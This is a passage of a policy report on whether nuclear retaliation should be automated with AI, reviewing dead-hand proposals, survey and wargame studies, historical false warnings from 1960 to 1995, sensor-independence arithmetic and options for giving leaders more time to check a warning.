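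Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, a report for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, described this as giving AI control over the launch button. That is accurate for the day of the attack, although the president would have approved the menu beforehand. The proposal was more tentative than its title. Lowther and McGiffin listed three alternatives: a much stronger second strike, a policy of striking first on intelligence that an attack was imminent, and new American weapons close to an adversary's borders, which would put it under the same time pressure and perhaps push it into arms control. They admitted that AI had failed many times and that a system could not learn from repeated nuclear wars as a Go program learns from repeated games. They said their main concern was the shrinking decision time, not which option Washington chose. Five years later, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than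 Ever*, their article in War on the Rocks, renewed the case, citing the growth of the Chinese and North Korean arsenals and Russia's nuclear threats, but claimed only that an AI-enabled system would partially address the problem.

In *Whither Skynet?*, the most detailed reply, O'Brien (2019) argues that the threat is exaggerated. Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is harder to track than an ordinary intercontinental missile, but he says it is slower over a long flight, which would give leaders more warning. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo can threaten ports but not STRATCOM's headquarters in Nebraska. Submarines off the American coast have been able to fire cruise missiles at Washington for decades. O'Brien interprets these weapons as attempts to get past American missile defences, which is how Vladimir Putin has presented them.

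O'Brien's other objection is that an automatic system would have to rely on poor evidence. A Go board shows where every stone lies, but in a crisis an adversary will feed false data to the sensors, and in a war it will destroy some of them. A system that treats lost data as a sign of attack will start wars by accident. O'Brien asks how a system designed to ignore such losses would solve the problem any better than the people it replaces. He also doubted that computers could handle ambiguous information as well as people. Better software may remove that doubt, but it won't resolve the dilemma over lost data, because the system would still lack the evidence it needs.

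The proposal would also remove Perimeter's main safeguard, waiting for nuclear explosions before acting. To respond within six minutes, the system would have to act on a warning, when the evidence of an attack is weakest.

### Whether anyone would believe the machine

No state is known to have backed a threat in a crisis with automated launch, so there is no historical record of how credible such a threat would be. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested such threats on British citizens and members of Parliament (MPs). Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe at the first sign that NATO was using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin would decide whether to carry out the threat. In the other, Russian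 AI would launch automatically if the early-warning system detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order, and in the second they had also confirmed that the system was on.

In the first two studies, each citizen read one of these versions. The second study dropped the sentences stating whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision, because they might have exaggerated the contrast. The MPs, who were far fewer, each read both versions in random order.

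| Effect of automating the threat | Citizens, September 2023 | Citizens, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | about 1,060 | 117 |
| Perceived chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO crossed the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant change (38.5% to 39.1%) |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower | No significant change | About 9 points lower |
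| Perceived chance of accidental use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant change (26.3% to 28.2%) |

In the first study, the share of citizens who strongly opposed crossing Putin's line rose from 10.9 to 20 per cent when the threat was automatic. The MPs' answers are harder to explain, because they were no more inclined to believe the automatic threat but were less willing to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two explanations, both untested. MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when they could not bargain with the other side's decision-maker, or they may have expected the public to forgive a retreat more easily if a machine had forced it.

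The 2025 version of the paper also reports the MPs' estimates after a vague warning from Putin that did not mention nuclear weapons. On average, they put the chance of Russian nuclear use at 34.3 per cent after that warning, 38.5 per cent after the explicit threat and 39.1 per cent after the automatic one. Most of the small increase therefore came from making the threat explicit, which a leader can do without building an automatic system.

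The experiment also tested an aggressor trying to keep what it had seized, rather than a state deterring a nuclear attack on itself, so it gives only indirect support for using automation defensively. Schwartz and Horowitz leave defensive uses to future research and insist that their results do not mean states should adopt these systems.

In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) also warn that a state might claim to have an automatic retaliation system without building one, if the claim itself brings an advantage. In a real crisis, an opponent would have no confirmed report that the system was on, and governments are unlikely to reveal the source code because an enemy might find a weakness in it. Schwartz and Horowitz think the claim could still work, because an opponent might back down at a modest probability that it was true, although a state caught lying would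 find it harder to get others to believe its next claim.

A state could bluff about having an automatic retaliation system, which weakens the argument for building one to make its threats credible. If opponents believe the bluff, the state deters them without the danger of a real system. If they have learned to expect bluffs, a real system adds little deterrence and is still dangerous. Only a state that could prove its claim would gain much from building the system, and outsiders have no reliable way to check even the opposite claim, that people remain in control.

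### Players who feared losing command

The argument about dead leaders has some support from wargames. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran the same game with 580 players in 115 teams at places including the Naval War College, Stanford and Sandia National Laboratories. Each team played the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country whose equally strong neighbour was taking over a border region. Some teams learned that the neighbour could probably use a cyberattack to stop them launching nuclear weapons, some learned that they could do this to the neighbour, some learned both, and some learned neither. The teams wrote a plan for a mild version of the crisis, and most then wrote another for a severe one, in which the neighbour invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first.

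The players mostly held back from using nuclear weapons, although many strategists would expect a government that fears losing command to fire while it still can. No team used them in the mild crisis. In the severe crisis only 9 per cent did, and all of those teams had been told they could disable the other side's command system. Among players whose own command system was vulnerable and who could not disable the other side's, about 60 per cent said in the mild crisis that the vulnerability made them more restrained.

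But some of the vulnerable teams tried to make retaliation independent of the threatened network. One planned to "emphasize dead hand orders to our strategic nuclear forces". Another would have ordered junior commanders to retaliate against either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system, and would have told the enemy about the order. A third wanted to announce that every nuclear site, including the submarines, had automatic authority to retaliate after a nuclear attack or if "we lose the war". Schneider and colleagues write that many teams turned to delegation or automation, but their article gives no count, so the game is evidence that the temptation exists but not of how common it is. The researchers also made the cyber threat in the game much more effective than they thought likely in reality.

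The conditions the teams set for automatic launch are more alarming than their interest in automation. Perimeter required a nuclear explosion, but these players would have let a cyberattack or a conventional defeat start a nuclear war, and they settled on this within a three-hour game. Schneider and colleagues recommend making command networks harder to disable, with fewer central hubs and more routes between them. A government that did this would have less reason to want an automatic system. Schneider's 2026 follow-up, *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, adds that highly centralised command nodes can create incentives for deliberate escalation.

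### Comparing the losses

A simple comparison shows how much automation has to achieve. Suppose one system fires on every alarm, while another sends each alarm to people for review. Let p be the chance that an alarm is real, r the share of false launches that review stops, and d the added chance that review defeats a real retaliation, for example because the leaders die before they decide. Let F be the loss from a false launch and L the loss from a failed retaliation. Review is better when

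(1 − p) · r · F > p · d · L.

The left side is the expected loss that review prevents, and the right side is the expected loss that it causes. If p = 0.01, r = 0.9 and d = 0.1, the left side is 0.891F and the right side is 0.001L, so automation is better only if a failed retaliation is more than 891 times as bad as a false launch. These values are illustrative and nobody has measured them, although every recorded warning of a nuclear attack has been false. A ratio that high seems unlikely, because a false launch kills millions and probably brings a real attack in return. When a retaliation fails, the enemy has already struck, and the state loses its chance to punish the attacker and perhaps to prevent further salvos.

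Other inputs produce very different results. The last column shows how many times worse a failed retaliation must be than a false launch for automatic retaliation to be the better choice.

| Illustrative case | p | r | d | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 891 |
| Stricter trigger, so that nine alarms in ten are real | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Leaders likely to die before they decide | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 99 |
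| Stricter trigger and leaders likely to die | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| Reviewers who accept nearly every alarm | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 99 |
| Secure second strike | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.001 | 89,100 |

The quality of the trigger matters most. On these numbers, automation is a reasonable choice with a trigger like Perimeter's, which waits for nuclear explosions, and the better choice if the leaders are also likely to die. A system that fires on a warning is closer to the first row. The fifth row is a problem for defenders of human control as it works now, because a president who follows the script after a 30-second briefing stops few false launches and so offers little advantage over a machine.

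These figures assume an alarm has already occurred, so they leave out the main benefit supporters claim, which is deterring attacks. To include it, let m be the number of false alarms a year that would trigger the automatic system, and c the amount by which automation lowers the yearly chance of an attack. If an attack and a false launch are equally bad, and losses from failed retaliation are negligible, automation is better when c is greater than m · r. With one such false alarm a century and r still at 0.9, automation would have to lower the yearly chance of attack by more than 0.9 percentage points. If that chance were only 0.1 per cent to begin with, even eliminating it would not be enough to justify automation.

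If a false alarm instead set off the system only once in 10,000 years, the required reduction would fall to 0.009 percentage points, and lowering the chance of attack from 0.1 to 0.09 per cent would justify automation. So stronger deterrence could reverse the result if the machine was reliable enough. But nobody could confirm such reliability from the machine's record in service or measure how many attacks it had deterred, so a government that adopted automation on these grounds would be relying on estimates it could not check.

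A state would also gain little from automatic retaliation if its forces could already survive a first strike. An attacker facing a 90 per cent chance of retaliation from a state that reviews its alarms has nearly as much reason to hold back as one facing certain retaliation.

### Keeping retaliation in human hands

A state that fears decapitation can preserve retaliation without automating it. The most effective way is a secure second strike, which Schwartz and Horowitz call the surest protection for a nuclear-armed state facing automated threats. Lowther and McGiffin also put it first among their alternatives, and suggested moving American land-based missiles from silos to roads and railways. They acknowledged that this would radically change a modernisation plan already expected to cost $494 billion over ten years, and would mean accepting many American deaths before any response. Automating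 retaliation would reduce those deaths only if it deterred the attack or destroyed weapons that the enemy had not yet fired.

Weapons that survive an attack still need someone to command them. O'Brien suggests mobile command posts, duplicate communications and restoring in-flight refueling for the president's aircraft, which would give a president extra hours to decide in relative safety. The United States once kept missiles that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads, so that commanders could send a launch order if other links failed. Perimeter's rockets did much the same job, but a state can have such rockets without the automatic transfer of authority.

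If the leader dies, a law of succession can determine who takes over. In the United States the vice-president comes first, followed by the Speaker of the House, the president pro tempore of the Senate and the members of the cabinet in a fixed order. Succession fits the requirements for deliberation well, because someone who holds legal authority at that moment makes a fresh decision. It might work badly in the hours after an attack, because officers would have to find out who was alive, connect that person to the forces and explain the situation to someone who might never have taken part in an exercise. Two people might also each believe they were president. Practice can reduce these problems but not remove them.

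Devolution gives military commanders the authority to launch if they lose contact with the leadership. Schwartz and Horowitz note that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated this authority in various circumstances, and cite the political scientist Vipin Narang's warning that rogue officers could then release the weapons themselves. In Britain's unusual form of devolution, each new prime minister writes a letter to the commanders of the missile submarines, who are to open it only if an attack has destroyed the government. The letter may tell them to retaliate, not to retaliate, or to use their own judgement.

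Devolution does not fully meet the requirements either. In both the British arrangement and Perimeter, a lost connection helps to unlock the authority to launch, so both fail if the requirements are applied strictly. Yet without such an arrangement, a state that has lost all its leaders cannot retaliate. If a government insists on keeping that option, devolving the decision to people is a less dangerous exception to the requirements than automating it. A submarine commander can spend days listening for signs that the government has survived, and has nothing to gain by hurrying. There is also a real chance that the commander will refuse to launch if the written orders leave the decision to their judgement, but much less of one if the orders are simply to retaliate.

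### Small forces that an enemy could destroy

These alternatives are hardest for a state with few weapons, no missile submarines that can hide for months and a leadership concentrated in one place. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019), as cited by Schwartz and Horowitz, suggests that leaders without a secure second strike might see automation as a way to deter decapitation attempts. In the comparison above, d is large for such a state. If human review leaves it only a 10 per cent chance of retaliating, making retaliation nearly certain would change an attacker's calculation far more than it would for the United States.

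Autocrats have a further motive to automate. A ruler who fears a coup will not want to give officers the authority to launch, and naming a successor creates a rival. An automatic system could retaliate without the ruler having to trust anyone else with the decision. Schwartz and Horowitz therefore think a claim to have automated retaliation would be more believable from a regime known to distrust its own military.

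North Korea comes closest to this description. In September 2022 its parliament adopted a law that gives Kim Jong Un, as president of state affairs, all decisive powers over nuclear weapons. Under the law, if a hostile attack endangers the command system, a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately" according to a plan decided in advance. This may mean only that officers have standing orders to launch, and there is no public evidence of an automatic launch system. The ambiguity may suit Kim, since he can make the claim without building such a system and his enemies cannot disprove it.

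The condition in the law is very broad. It requires only that an attack has put the command system in danger, not that a nuclear weapon has exploded or that Kim is dead or out of contact. A conventional strike on a headquarters might satisfy it, and so might a cyberattack or a failure that officers mistake for one. The states with the strongest motive to automate also tend to have the fewest sensors for telling these events apart, so their p is low while their d is high. On the illustrative figures, a failed retaliation would still have to be 99 times as bad as a false launch for automation to serve better. Automation also doesn't protect the missiles themselves, so it cannot retaliate if the first strike destroys them.

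The case for automation is therefore strongest for a small, vulnerable state that can ensure that its system launches only after confirmed nuclear explosions on its own territory. Even such a state could achieve much of the same effect with mobile missiles and standing orders to a few officers. Its enemies also influence the choice. South Korea has openly planned to strike North Korea's leadership in a war, which gives Kim Jong Un a reason to ensure that retaliation does not depend on his survival. Seoul could weaken that motive by dropping the plan, but it would give up a threat that it believes helps deter him.

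## Checking a warning and making time to check it

To decide whether to retaliate, people need a way to tell a false warning from a real attack and enough time to use it. Warning systems have produced several serious false alarms since 1960, and declassified papers show in some detail how officers recognised them.

### The Moon over Greenland, 1960

On 5 October 1960, the radar station at Thule in Greenland mistook the rising Moon for missiles. It had been in limited service for less than a week. Air Defense Command's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official history of the radar network, records that the echoes set off alarm level five at NORAD, then the highest. NORAD's staff doubted the alarm because the computer predicted no impact points, as it should have done for incoming missiles. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning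 1945-1972*, a history written for the Pentagon, add that Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, also treated the alarm as false. Neither account mentions Khrushchev's visit to New York, which is prominent in Schlosser's version, so the missing impact points are the better-documented reason for doubt.

Both histories also omit how many minutes it took to dismiss the alarm. The radar scanned the sky with two fan-shaped beams, one above the other, and the Moon entered the upper beam 20 minutes after the lower one. A missile would have crossed that gap much sooner. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) notes that some accounts describe a calm check of the system and others a "sense of panic". Time's *Reaching for the Moon* reports that bombers waited on runways while a radar engineer, woken at home in New Jersey, listened to a description of the signals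 over the telephone.

Engineers soon filtered out the Moon, but test equipment and vehicles driving near the antennas then caused other false alarms. These appeared in only one beam, and NORAD's staff did not overreact to them. Later, satellites and their debris began to trigger both beams at the Greenland and Alaska stations, so agreement between the beams was no longer good evidence of a missile. The engineers installed another filter in July 1961 to address this.

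### Test data and a faulty chip at NORAD, 1979–80

At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon's command centre telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. A warning system had indicated a missile launch from a submarine off Oregon, but a radar had in fact picked up an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom later said the call made him wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

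The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes an account of the alarm of 9 November 1979 by Robert Gates, later secretary of defence, who heard it from Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, rang him at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski asked for confirmation and told Odom to make sure that Strategic Air Command was launching its planes. Odom rang back with a figure of 2,200. Brzezinski had concluded that the United States had to hit back, and he was a minute from calling the president when Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

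NORAD's computers had displayed a simulated attack as if it were real. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) recounts that missile crews under the Great Plains strapped themselves into their chairs to prepare for launch. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard. The press heard that someone had loaded the wrong training tape, but NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote to the Air Force chief of staff that four months of tests had failed to reproduce the fault. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

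Sensor data gave grounds to doubt the warning. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, says that low tension with Moscow made staff sceptical from the start and that radar stations reported no attack to the warning centre. Another account by the organisation says that leaders decided against retaliation after six minutes, when satellite data did not confirm any missiles. The timing is unsettled, as the headline of a later National Security Archive posting says NORAD reached a conclusion after eight minutes. However, it gives that conclusion as "Attack Was Underway", which does not match any of the other accounts.

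A faulty 46-cent chip caused the false alarms of June 1980. NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to show that the lines were working. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. According to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), SAC's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles at about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, and more 18 seconds later. SAC's duty controller sent bomber crews to start their engines, and his staff rang NORAD, which had no sign of a launch.

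All the command posts decided within minutes that the data were false, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. SAC could check the sensors itself because the satellites and one of the radars sent it data directly, as well as through NORAD. Even so, the incident lasted about half an hour, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander confirmed that there was no threat.

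On 6 June the error occurred again while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and the bomber crews started their engines again. Engineers had installed a program after 3 June to recognise a repeat of the fault, but it did not immediately identify this one, according to *False Missile Alert* (1980), a Department of Defense memorandum to Carter. Budura's briefing paper *3/6 June False Indications* (1980) records that the military then adopted a new rule that SAC would not move its forces until NORAD had expressed confidence in its system or direct sensor data had arrived. *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a report by congressional auditors at the GAO, explains that NORAD addressed the 1979 problem by building a separate facility so that test data could no longer enter the live system.

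Hart and Goldwater also counted the conferences that officers held to judge warnings. Duty officers held missile display conferences to discuss unclear data. A threat assessment conference added more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and a missile attack conference would have brought in the president.

| Conferences | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
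| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

A possible threat therefore came up about every four days, and about one in 37 of these led to a threat assessment conference. The four conferences concerned the falling rocket body, the simulated attack, the faulty chip and a real Soviet exercise. In the exercise, on 15 March 1980, submarines launched four missiles near the Kuril Islands, and the area one of them might hit appeared to include Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980) told Brzezinski in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the conference ended after five minutes, once the impact points were known. The sensors had worked correctly that night, but the officers had been unsure where the missiles were going.

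Up to 1980, no missile attack conference had met, so these procedures had never brought a president onto a call to judge a warning.

### Sunlight and a research rocket, 1983 and 1995

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system that had entered service only the year before falsely reported five American missiles. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, the Sun, the satellite and the American missile fields had lined up so that high clouds reflected as much sunlight as possible towards the sensor. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, doubted the report because he thought nobody would start a war with five missiles. A Chatham House account adds that he knew the system was patchy and trusted his intuition, perhaps without realising he was making a choice. He told the journalist David Hoffman that he had decided within about five minutes.

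Accounts differ on what he did next. The Arms Control Association writes that he refused to pass the alert to Moscow, while Chatham House says he reported it to his superiors as a false alarm. If Chatham House is right, others still had a chance to disagree with him. His main reason was weaker than its fame suggests. It depended on how he assumed the Americans would attack, and a small strike meant to kill the Soviet leadership might have looked much like what he saw.

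On 25 January 1995, Russian radars detected a large rocket rising off the coast of Norway. It carried instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice never reached the radar crews. The alarm reached Boris Yeltsin, who said he had activated his mobile command system for nuclear weapons. Podvig (2005), in *Reducing the risk of accidental launch*, points out that Russia has never officially disclosed the details, so outsiders cannot reliably say who doubted the warning, or after how many minutes. The Russian military insisted that its system had stopped the alarm at the right time.

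CISAC's *If It's Broke, Don't Fix It*, an article from a Stanford research centre, says that the Russians had identified the 1995 Norwegian rocket by the time the alarm reached Yeltsin, and that accidental war was never a possibility. Satellites may have helped. Geoffrey Forden, in a 2001 paper for the Cato Institute, argued that reliable satellites had reassured leaders in three of four major false alerts, one of them Russian, and that satellites had caused the fourth, the 1983 alert that Petrov handled.

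### What the record can show

These episodes can be seen as successes. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had been nowhere near nuclear war in June 1980, because people had recognised the machines' errors. Harold Brown, Carter's secretary of defence, expected more false alerts but told Carter that "human safeguards" left no chance of an irretrievable action. An opinion piece on the defence website Warrior Maven cites Hart and Goldwater's report and calls claims of a near miss greatly exaggerated. Much evidence supports this view. None of the American alarms described above reached the president, although Brzezinski was a minute from calling him in November 1979. The forces could also reverse every step they took. The 1995 alarm did reach the Russian president, but according to CISAC the Russians had identified the rocket by then.

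The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems are so complex that small faults combine in ways nobody has foreseen, and so tightly linked that the trouble spreads before anyone understands it. He saw serious accidents as a normal property of such systems, and argued that extra safety devices can add to the complexity. The Moon echoes and the chip fit this description fairly well. NORAD constantly sent out test messages to make the network safer, and those messages carried the false report of an attack.

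Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, applied Perrow's theory to nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). According to the National Security Archive, he argued that the false alerts could have ended much worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. He also thought officials were reluctant to learn from the alerts, because they blamed a chip or a man with the wrong tape when the fault lay in the design of the command system. That second criticism is only partly fair, because the military changed its message format, procedures and test facilities after 1980.

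A RAND report on accidental war uses fault trees, diagrams that show which failures must occur together to cause a disaster. By similar reasoning, the reassuring view is that a false alarm leads to war only if the sensors, the officers and finally the president all fail. Sagan objects that these failures are not independent, because a crisis makes a false alarm more believable to everyone at once. The Archive notes that false warnings did occur during the Cuban missile crisis and remained almost unknown for years.

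The statistics cannot settle the argument. If officers had a 2 per cent chance of disastrously misjudging each possible threat they discussed, there would be an average of about two disasters a year. They would still have had about a 5 per cent chance of getting through all 147 conferences in the Hart–Goldwater count without one, so that record alone cannot confidently rule out such a failure rate. By the same reasoning, the record of the four threat assessment conferences alone cannot rule out a failure rate of 50 per cent.

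Only the cases that ended well are available for study. If an alarm had led to a large nuclear war, there would probably be no Senate report on it and few survivors to study it. The record would therefore show a series of successful checks whether the system was very safe or the world was lucky. Podvig (2025) draws the modest conclusion for the Soviet side that accidents have occurred and that the worst remains possible even though it has not happened.

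The record of false alarms is better evidence of how checks work than of how often they fail. Officers dismissed the alarms of 1960 and June 1980 partly because the data were too crude for a real attack. The 1960 data had no impact points, and the numbers in June 1980 kept changing. Looking for such flaws would have helped much less in November 1979, when the alarm came from a simulation designed to look like an attack. The clearest evidence against that alarm came from sensors that the fault had not affected.

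Warnings from new equipment also deserve particular suspicion, because false alarms are more common early in a warning system's life (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2016). When they gave false alarms, Thule had been running for a few days and Petrov's satellites for about a year. NORAD's computer system had come into use in 1979. Wright expected China to encounter similar surprises as it built its own warning system, which it has since begun to do.

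### Why a second sensor is worth so much

Because attacks are so rare, an alarm from even a very accurate sensor can be more likely to be false than real. Suppose, for illustration, that on any given occasion there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that an attack is under way, and that a sensor detects 99 per cent of real attacks but also raises a false alarm 0.1 per cent of the time when there is none. In a million such occasions there would be about 100 real attacks, and the sensor would detect about 99 of them. It would also raise about 1,000 false alarms. Only 99 of roughly 1,100 alarms, or about 9 per cent, would therefore be real.

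A second sensor that is equally good and fails for completely different reasons would confirm 98 of the 99 real attacks and only one of the 1,000 false alarms, so an alarm from both would be real about 99 per cent of the time. This is the reason for the American two-sensor rule. Satellites and radars detect missiles by different physical means, so a single fault is unlikely to cause a false alarm in both.

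If the second sensor shares the fault that misled the first, it will repeat the false alarm. The chance of a real attack stays at 9 per cent, even though the leader now hears that two systems agree. In most real cases, the sensors share some faults but not others. The table gives the chance that an attack is real when both sensors report one, in peacetime and in a crisis where the starting chance is 1 in 100.

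| Chance that the second sensor repeats a false alarm | Peacetime | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 99% | 99.99% |
| 1% | 91% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 49.5% | 99% |
| 50% | 16% | 95% |
| 100% (same fault) | 9% | 91% |

In peacetime, even a small overlap between the sensors' faults makes a second alarm much less informative. If one false alarm in ten also deceives the second sensor, two alarms together make a real attack no more likely than not. The figures in the crisis column are all high because the leader already thought an attack quite likely. A single alarm then raises the probability to 91 per cent, and an alarm from a second sensor with the same fault adds nothing. This illustrates Sagan's worry, though the 91 per cent is only as reliable as the guess of 1 in 100 used to calculate it.

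The second sensor is also useful when it detects nothing. If one sensor reports an attack and an independent one that should have seen it does not, the chance that the attack is real falls to about 0.1 per cent in peacetime and 9 per cent in the crisis. The alarm of November 1979 ended because of a missing second detection of this kind. Even if two independent sensors both report an attack in peacetime, the chance that it is real is only about 99 per cent. A leader would need 99.99 per cent if a mistaken launch were 10,000 times as bad as waiting.

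### AI classifiers in the warning system

Developers hope that AI will improve these figures. A classifier is a program that sorts signals into categories, such as missile and not missile. According to Agahi, the software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 classified objects by their speed, shape and altitude. A system could also compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or look for unusual readings that suggest a faulty sensor. A classifier trained on many examples of sunlight on clouds might well have prevented Petrov's alarm.

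No country has ever detected a nuclear missile attack, so developers have no real examples for training a classifier. They can train it to recognise launches using data from test flights, space launches and the conventional missiles fired in recent wars, but for nuclear attacks they have to use simulations, which contain only the attacks and faults that somebody has imagined. Nobody can measure the 99 per cent detection rate in the example either, because showing it with 95 per cent confidence would take about 300 real attacks without a miss. Agahi argues that deciding whether a launch is a threat takes political and military context that an AI system may lack. The launches in the Soviet exercise of March 1980, for example, were real, so deciding whether they were a threat took that kind of context.

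Shared software is a more practical danger, and designers have some control over it. Suppose a new filter cuts the false alarm rate from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent. A single alarm would then be real about half the time, up from 9 per cent. Engineers might sensibly install such a good filter behind both the satellites and the radars. But if the two copies learned from the same simulated data, they may make the same mistakes. If the second copy repeats one false alarm in ten, agreement between them means a real attack about 91 per cent of the time. The president would be less certain than with two cruder but fully independent filters, which gave 99 per cent.

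Sensor fusion can also make a warning harder to check. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to combine data from several sensors, which would reduce false positives and speed up the confirmation of threats. A program that has all the data can notice patterns that no single sensor shows. But it produces a single judgement, and a fault in the program affects how it interprets the data from every sensor. In June 1980 SAC could compare NORAD's processed data with reports that came straight from the sensors. If NORAD's messages had been its only source, SAC would have had to judge them only by the strange numbers they contained.

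A state that wants both accuracy and independence could keep the warning chains separate until a person compares them. A different team would train each chain's classifier on different data, and the raw sensor reports would reach the command posts without passing through the AI. This costs more and loses some of the benefit of fusion. The fused assessment can still supplement the separate warnings, as long as nobody counts it as independent confirmation. The state should also treat each retrained version as new equipment, which has had a higher rate of false alarms in the past.

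Too much doubt is also a problem. Hart and Goldwater noticed an air of confusion in the command posts after the staff had decided that the data were false. They asked whether the same people could have dealt with a real attack if stray data had come first. An adversary would have a reason to cause that confusion. So a warning system needs a way to restore confidence after a fault, which is partly why NORAD switched to a backup computer on 6 June.

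### Ways to gain time

A missile's flight time limits how long a warning can be checked only because the plans require an answer before the missile lands. Blair would remove that requirement by ending launch on warning, his term for what this report calls launch under attack. He would also scrap the silo missiles, which he describes as "use-or-lose" forces, and make protecting command links the top priority of modernisation, even at the expense of new weapons. A president who did not have to answer a warning could wait to see whether any weapons detonated, which would have resolved the doubt within half an hour in every case described above.

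The main objection to giving up launch on warning is that an enemy who knew the missiles would stay in their silos could plan to destroy them all, and might find an attack more attractive. Losing them would be serious but not decisive. Blair estimates that two submarines on patrol in the Pacific could fire about 200 warheads, so the attacker would still face devastating retaliation. The command network is a bigger problem, because surviving weapons are of little use to a government that cannot send them orders. A government could also preserve some of the deterrent effect by keeping the technical ability to launch on warning while training its president and officers not to rely on it, since no attacker could be sure that it would hold back. But officers who keep the ability will probably go on practising it, and the pressure on the president that Blair describes will probably continue.

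Lowering alert levels, or de-alerting, makes a fast launch physically impossible. For instance, a state can store warheads apart from their missiles, so that preparing a launch takes hours or days. Neither a false alarm nor a hasty president could then cause a nuclear strike within minutes. The standard objection is that a crisis would start a race to re-alert. Whichever side re-alerted its missiles first would have an advantage for a few hours, and the other side would see the work and might interpret it as preparation for an attack. This would create the premium on haste that Schelling warned against. A Hudson Institute paper describes the debate as a tension between the risk of deliberate use and the risk of accident.

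Partial measures avoid the race but may achieve little. *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* (Podvig, 2006) argues that cutting the number of warheads on high alert to about 500 on each side would not reduce the danger. Russia's forces would remain about as vulnerable to a first strike, so its leaders would have the same reason to launch quickly. De-alerting works best for forces that could survive an attack while off alert, which are also the forces that least need to be on high alert.

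Survivable forces therefore have to come first. Blair wants what he calls a true retaliatory posture, based on missile submarines and quick evacuation of the president and successors to command centres that can survive and keep working. Many of the costs and obstacles also apply to alternatives to automatic retaliation, but submarines have a further disadvantage. While they give their owner more time to check a warning, they leave the state they threaten with less, because a missile fired from a nearby submarine arrives in about half the time of one from another continent. Keeping submarines far from an adversary's coast would reduce this effect, although neither side could easily verify that the other was doing it.

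Bombers also give commanders time to check a warning. Wainstein and colleagues point out that SAC could launch bombers on an ambiguous warning and call them back, an option that missiles did not provide. A commander can protect the bomber force without deciding on war, and Hart and Goldwater defended the decision to start the engines in June 1980 on those grounds. The danger is that the other side may see the alert and react to it. After the alarms, journalists asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet officers might respond to an American alert and set off a chain reaction. One official would say only that he hoped the Soviets had safeguards as good as the American ones.

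Crisis hotlines should help with this kind of misunderstanding. In 1976 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a protocol that updated their hotline agreement for urgent nuclear messages. The National Security Archive believes the protocol remained entirely secret until 2013. But a hotline helps only if someone uses it in time. Leonid Brezhnev's message to Carter about the false alert of November 1979 arrived five days after the event. It complained that the alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Hardliners in Washington drafted the reply, which a State Department adviser thought gratuitously insulting.

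A government would deny an attack whether or not it had launched one, so a denial over a hotline should hardly change the estimated odds of an attack. A hotline is more useful for information that the other side can check. A message that names a research rocket, its launch site and its flight path can be compared with the radar track. Norway's notice might have made this comparison possible in 1995 if it had reached the right people. A government can also use a hotline to admit that it launched a single missile by accident, a claim that an attacker has little reason to invent if more missiles are about to follow.

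### Who gets the minutes that AI saves

Governments find faster processing the easiest option to accept because it changes neither their forces nor their war plans. If software confirms or dismisses a warning sooner, the president should have longer to think, but the president may never get that extra time.

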